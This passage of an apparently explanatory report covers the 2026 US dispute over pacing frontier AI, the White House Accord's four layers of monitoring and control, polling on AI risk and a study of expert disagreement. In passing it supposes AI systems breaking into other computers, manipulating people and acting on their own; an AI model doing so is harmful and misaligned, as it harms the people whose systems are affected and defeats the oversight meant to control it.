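2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some forms of this need government support, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.
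3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. A delay that short largely avoids Matthew Barnett's objection that a pause needs ever more policing.

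Amodei's second step is much more open to criticism. An agreement among the leading companies to limit their own progress, with the government's approval, looks a lot like a cartel. He says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase critics can easily use against the proposal.

The kind of limit determines who would benefit. Suppose the leading company's model scores 100 on some measure of ability, a rival's scores 80, and both improve by 10% a month. The rival will reach 100 in a little over two months. If a rule holds everyone to 3% a month, the rival will need about seven and a half months, so the leader's head start more than triples. If the rule instead forbids anyone to go above 100 for a year, the rival will catch up within three months. Anthropic was arguably the leading company in September 2026, so it would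 gain from a limit on speed and lose from a fixed ceiling.

### The four versions of the charge in September

The accusation of world government belongs mainly to the necessity version of the charge, which holds that preventing an AI catastrophe requires pervasive control. *The New American*, the magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society, presented the calls for restraint as a scheme for global control. Trump used similar language on September 22, when he rejected "globalist" control of AI (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). Peter Thiel had been making a religious version of this argument for two years.

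Amodei's essay does not support the charge of authoritarian control. His third step is for governments to try to reach an agreement, and a government that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would let member countries bomb a country that never joined. Trump himself carried out a small part of Amodei's third step that month when he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety.

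Trump's stronger objection was that the United States could not risk losing a race with China. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would catch up, and Amodei accepts this when he worries about putting AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Trump's evidence was weaker. He wrote that Xi had "just announced" that China would not stand in AI's way, but did not say where. The day before, China's minister of state security had published an article warning that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order.

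The writer Michael Lind compared the alarm about AI with Covid, an example that suits the drift version of the charge. During the pandemic, democratic governments closed schools and banned gatherings on expert advice, and some kept the rules for longer than the evidence justified. Fear can make people accept restrictions they would normally reject. But nearly every democracy ended its restrictions on movement and gatherings within about three years. Those restrictions also applied to everybody, while Amodei's plan would apply to a few companies.

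*Reason* argued that safety fears make AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands. Jeremy Howard made the same objection to licensing, and events since 2023 have strengthened it. Anthropic had offered Mythos, one of its most capable models, for defensive cybersecurity instead of selling it to everyone. That was probably a sensible precaution, but it left most researchers unable to study the model and gave the chosen customers an advantage. Embedded evaluators would reduce the secrecy without making the models more widely available.

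David Sacks had been attacking Anthropic's motives for almost a year. In October 2025 he accused the company of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, and blamed it for the wave of state AI bills. The accusation does not fit California's SB 53 well, because that law, which Anthropic had supported, spares start-ups its heaviest duties. A pact among the leading companies to limit progress would fit it better.

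By September 2026 Sacks was describing a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the coming midterm elections and to competition from open-source AI. Companies that sell access to closed models have a reason to fear free ones. But that motive doesn't explain Coxon, who had just given up his shares, and the break-in at Hugging Face was real, whether or not anyone exploited it afterwards.

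Trump also questioned the companies' motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to make the companies look suspicious, but his question is also a problem for Sacks's theory, because a company that captures its regulator expects to profit. The example of Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, partly answers Trump. It supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, while competitors complained that limits on advertising would protect its dominance. The law did not bankrupt Philip Morris, and its support shows that an industry leader can want regulation for selfish reasons, though not that regulating cigarettes was a mistake.

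The Pentagon's four-word slogan expresses the association version of the charge. Scribner (2026) describes the connections in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Groups linked to effective altruism have funded AI safety work for years, and *Time* magazine found deep ties between the movement and Anthropic's early staff and funders. Neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. The connections are real, but they can't explain why Altman and Musk responded favourably or show whether AI agents will attack more computers next year.

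Trump's remark about a strong and smart president is more relevant to the meaning of "authoritarian" than anything in Amodei's essay. A president is subject to elections and courts, but if he is the only control on AI, nobody outside the executive branch can check how he uses it. Davidson and colleagues had warned that AI could let a head of government do without the soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders. Calling opponents of a technology traitors is also a greater threat to free debate than asking companies to admit evaluators.

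### Who was behind the backlash?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) turned the accusation of a coordinated campaign back on the accusers. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, and identified dozens of accounts that promoted attacks on AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluation group METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Each had circulated long before Coxon's resignation and spiked immediately after it.

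Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for the industry. He names the industry-affiliated political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the investment firm a16z and the *All-In* podcast. He also names Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and doesn't disclose its donors. Its first executive director, Brian Chau, had called the 2023 licensing proposal totalitarian.

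He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few critics on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, dismissed the safety fears as industry hype.

Johnston's method limits what he can prove. He searched for particular attacks and then looked at who made them, so naturally the accounts he identified attacked AI safety. People who work in technology or politics also post about AI more often than others do, so a search for the most vocal critics will find many insiders even if most critics are outsiders. To measure the industry's share, he would need a random sample of everyone who criticised AI safety that month. He would also need a similar collection of posts from the other side, which might reveal an equally close network of safety groups and their donors.

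The timing of the criticism doesn't settle whether it was coordinated either. Coxon's announcement had reached 173 million views by September 25, so one would expect a sudden rise in criticism whether thousands of people were reacting separately or a campaign had organised them. Payments to the people posting, shared drafts or private instructions would be much better evidence of coordination.

Johnston is on one side of this fight. He founded the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking California's safety law. He admits that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise the risks of AI, and that any powerful interest deserves skepticism. His evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest promoted the attacks, but it is still unknown whether they planned them together. The government's part is public, since the Pentagon and the White House posted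 under their own names.

### Money on both sides

Sacks is right that AI safety has rich donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate of more than $1 billion mostly covers spending over roughly a decade, so the average is around $100 million a year.

The industry matched that annual figure with a single political committee, Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a disclosure law that did not call for a halt in AI development.

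Anthropic entered the contest in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A company that spends money to elect its future regulators deserves suspicion, whether it wants stricter rules or wants to avoid them.

The donors don't divide neatly into two camps. Open Philanthropy was an early donor to OpenAI, whose president later helped pay for the campaign against AI regulation. Coxon's announcement and Trump's posts were some of the most effective publicity, and they cost nothing.

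All these sums are small compared with the industry's own finances. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors that September, about thirty times Weiss-Blatt's estimate of everything the safety donors had ever spent. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the risk is purely a story told to politicians.

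### An accord without a law

The administration's policy was milder than its posts. In June, Trump had signed an order that allowed the government to examine powerful models before their release. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft gave officials 90 days, but the final order cut this to 30 after objections from Sacks and others in the industry.

On September 29, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The same day he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

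1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

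The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, and the text even includes the fear of AI systems breaking into other people's computers. The president had accepted much of the diagnosis but rejected binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

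| Question | Amodei's September plan | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it control? | Frontier AI companies | Frontier AI companies that agree to take part |
| What do the authorities watch? | Outside evaluators watch models, training and safety commitments | Company teams and outside auditors watch models and safety controls |
| Who decides, and can courts overrule them? | Companies and governments would agree on limits; courts could review any resulting law | Each company's board; there is no new legal duty for a court to enforce |
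| Can a later government undo it? | Yes, if it takes the form of an ordinary law | There is nothing to repeal, and companies can stop complying |
| Does it restrict speech or research? | It would limit how fast companies improve their models | No |

Nobody could reasonably call the accord authoritarian, but it has the weakness Dave Karpf had identified twelve days earlier. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that an industry should not design its own oversight, even if its leaders mean well. Karpf, who studies political communication, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public.

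Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and threatens large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator who earns $80,000 and has the same skills as Anthropic's staff will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators instead earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people who have also invested in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

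Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other companies. The accord came closer to what Karpf feared. He also cites Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already be much more aggressive toward AI companies. Trump's preference for existing law might therefore lead to strict enforcement under a different president, with less warning to companies than a new statute would give. California's public-nuisance lawsuit against OpenAI is one example of enforcement under existing law.

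Anthropic began carrying out the first step in October. It announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. This answers the worry that the company would suppress bad news, but not the objection from the writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

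That month Amodei moved closer to Karpf's position by proposing legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let in evaluators like METR's. The law would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and would also pace the progress of the most capable models. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while cooperating on safety.

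The speed limits would be the most intrusive of these measures. To enforce them, inspectors would have to know how a company uses AI in its own research, including research on models it may never release. That is far more than California requires, and it would let officials see valuable trade secrets. The limits would still affect only the few companies capable of such research, and inspectors would have no reason to read anyone's private messages.

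Congress was deadlocked in September, and Amodei's principles were still an outline at the start of December. The accord's signatories had written that it might eventually make sense to turn their promises into law. The American rules that were written specifically for frontier AI and enforceable in court were still state rules.

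## Whether the public divides by party

Many Republicans feared AI in September 2026, although by the middle of the month President Trump had made that fear sound like something only his opponents felt. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, ten days after Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster". As Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly.

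About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers. They differed more on other goals. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competing with countries like China, while Democrats put more on limiting environmental harm.

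### How worried people are

In a poll released on September 30, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned about it, so that figure doesn't mean that 73% expect a catastrophe. A poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June asked about likelihood instead, and 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, adds that only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left it off their list, so a politician who ignored AI would have lost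 few votes over it that summer.

Wording also changes how negative the public looks. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. When Pew Research Center offered a middle answer in June, 37% took it, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% chose good. Negative answers still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

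### Whether the party gap grew

Pew has asked about concern and excitement over AI for several years, and in that time Democrats have overtaken Republicans as the more concerned party. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that Republicans' concern had fallen by nine points since 2023, while Democrats' concern had risen. Roser gives the figures for 2026.

| Survey | Democrats more concerned than excited | Republicans more concerned than excited | Gap |
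|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans by 13 points |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats by 1 point |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats by 7 points |

This 20-point swing over three years came entirely before the political fight of September 2026. Trump's return to office and his support for the industry may explain part of it, since people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. But Democrats may also have reacted to news about jobs or data centres, and the trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

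YouGov found a similar change in concern about extinction. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That year conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals, by 45% to 42%. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figure was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Concern among conservatives was about the same as it had been before the president called the danger a hoax.

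Evidence on September is weaker because pollsters asked different questions before and after it. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an earlier May poll, YouGov (2026) found a wider gap between the parties on pessimism about AI's long-term effects. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how many people called AI's risks "very serious" in the week after Trump's posts.

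| Poll in 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 9–11 | Pessimistic about AI's effects on society | 59% | 46% | 13 points |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| YouGov, September 18–21 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

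The September gaps are the largest, and the questions about speed are similar enough to compare. If Democrats and Republicans each made up about two-fifths of the AP-NORC sample, its 22-point gap has a margin of error of six or seven points, so chance alone cannot explain it. Some of the increase might come from differences between the two pollsters, since YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to take surveys, while NORC recruits households at random.

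Quinnipiac asked the same question twice, and 55% of Americans in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The fight therefore changed national opinion little. But a national total can stay the same while the parties move apart, as it did in Pew's figures, where Democrats' concern rose by ten points between 2023 and 2026 and Republicans' fell by ten. The party gap has clearly grown since 2023. It probably grew again in September, but confirming that would require putting the same question to comparable samples.

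### Support for rules without trust in the rule-makers

Many Americans want AI to be regulated but distrust everyone who might regulate it. A person can also worry about AI and still oppose regulation.

Support for AI rules is broad. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The fear of government overreach behind the charge of authoritarian control is a minority view. In a 2024 Pew survey cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far.

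A poll from late 2025 found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes the parties as "of one mind" because party made no significant difference once the researchers adjusted for income, education, ideology and other characteristics. This overstates the agreement. The unadjusted gap was 12 points, and party and ideology overlap so much that adjusting for ideology removes much of the effect of party.

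Many Americans distrust both parties, the federal government and AI companies on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better, and 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In January, Fox News found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has been fairly steady since 2023, under presidents of both parties. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

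In 2025, Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI but differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

If the same people had answered both the Quinnipiac question on standards (86% in favour) and the Fox question on competence (63% doubtful), at least 49% would have held both views, because the two figures add up to 149%. This is only a rough guide, since the polls covered different groups eight months apart, but it suggests that many supporters of regulation already share critics' worries about incompetent or abusive regulators. A YouGov survey in March found that 76% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance.

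Public support does not settle whether a measure is authoritarian, because majorities sometimes support repression. Bostrom predicted that they would after the loss of a few cities. These pollsters also did not describe an agency that could refuse a licence, or inspectors with access to private data centres. "Independent safety standards" could mean anything from California's disclosure law to much stricter rules.

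### How framing changes the answers

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), says that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever the poll offered them, preferring them to both no regulation and a ban. Support for a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. Democrats were keener on government-led standards and international coordination, while Republicans were keener on measures presented as national security. Republican support for export controls was 11 points higher than Democratic support.

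The poll seems to suggest that Republicans will accept AI rules more readily when they are framed as competition with China than as safety, though it can't show how much of the difference comes from the framing, because export controls and safety standards are different policies.

The same poll found that 82% thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that it was controllable. Taken literally, that is close to what supporters of a halt want. Yet when Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people will agree with a strict condition on its own but choose a milder one when they see the alternatives.

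The research firm Engagious came closer to testing a political cue in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). It told respondents that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This helps to explain why the parties can differ less over rules than in how much they fear AI. Someone who doesn't believe in rogue AI may still want an off switch to deal with fraud, or because powerful machines usually have one. The finding also fits the earlier message test in which extinction was the least persuasive theme.

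None of these surveys measured the effect of a party label. To do that, a pollster would describe the same AI rule to everyone, tell a random third of the sample that Trump supports it, tell another third that leading Democrats do, and name nobody to the rest. The pollster could also vary the rule's stated purpose, describing it as protection from disaster, a limit on corporate power or a way to beat China. If about 60% of Republicans support the rule, the pollster would need roughly 1,500 Republicans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect among them. That is more people than most national polls interview from both parties combined. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that Trump's posts turned Republicans against AI safety remains a plausible guess, and the gap between the parties was already growing before those posts.

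### Where experts' reasoning diverges

If the dispute over AI risk is fundamentally ideological, the two sides should disagree mainly about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested a similar claim in *Why They Disagree*, using guests of the Lex Fridman podcast, a technology interview show, in episodes released from 2018 to March 2026.

Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third compared their work and produced the final version. The models sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgments. They also filled in premises that a speaker had left unsaid. For example, Yann LeCun argues that people will have AI assistants as capable as any AI that tries to manipulate them (a forecast), and that these assistants will block the manipulation as a spam filter blocks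 junk mail (cause and effect). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that keeps modifying itself, and that there is no second chance after extinction.

The models then compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each pairing an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one, and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82% of them. They searched each contradictory pair for root disagreements, which are those that don't follow from another disagreement in the same pair. If speakers disagreed equally about everything, each type of premise would cause disagreements in proportion to how often they used it.

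| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, in which opposing experts debated each other for months, also found that the dispute was about forecasts and causes. They warn that such disagreements could become conflicts of identity, which new evidence would do much less to resolve.

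The finding counts against the claim that warnings about AI are politics in disguise, but one host chose the guests, few of whom are politicians or ordinary voters. The method also records the reasons people give in public, which may not be their real reasons. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the comparisons behind the table. The study also covers views about the danger, not about what to do about it. Two people who agree that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone can still disagree about whether a government should license it, and values probably matter more to that second question.

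The study also doesn't establish that people who disagree about rogue AI share a fear of concentrated power. It counts the points on which two arguments conflict, so it isn't suited to measuring fears that both sides hold. Concentration comes up in the debate about jobs, but as a point of conflict. The investor Ray Dalio expects automation to widen inequality dangerously, while Altman expects it to make society richer.

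Quinnipiac's poll gives a better hint of common ground. When asked which concerned them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. But the 52% could have had a president, a technology billionaire or a terrorist in mind, and each of those fears would call for a different law.
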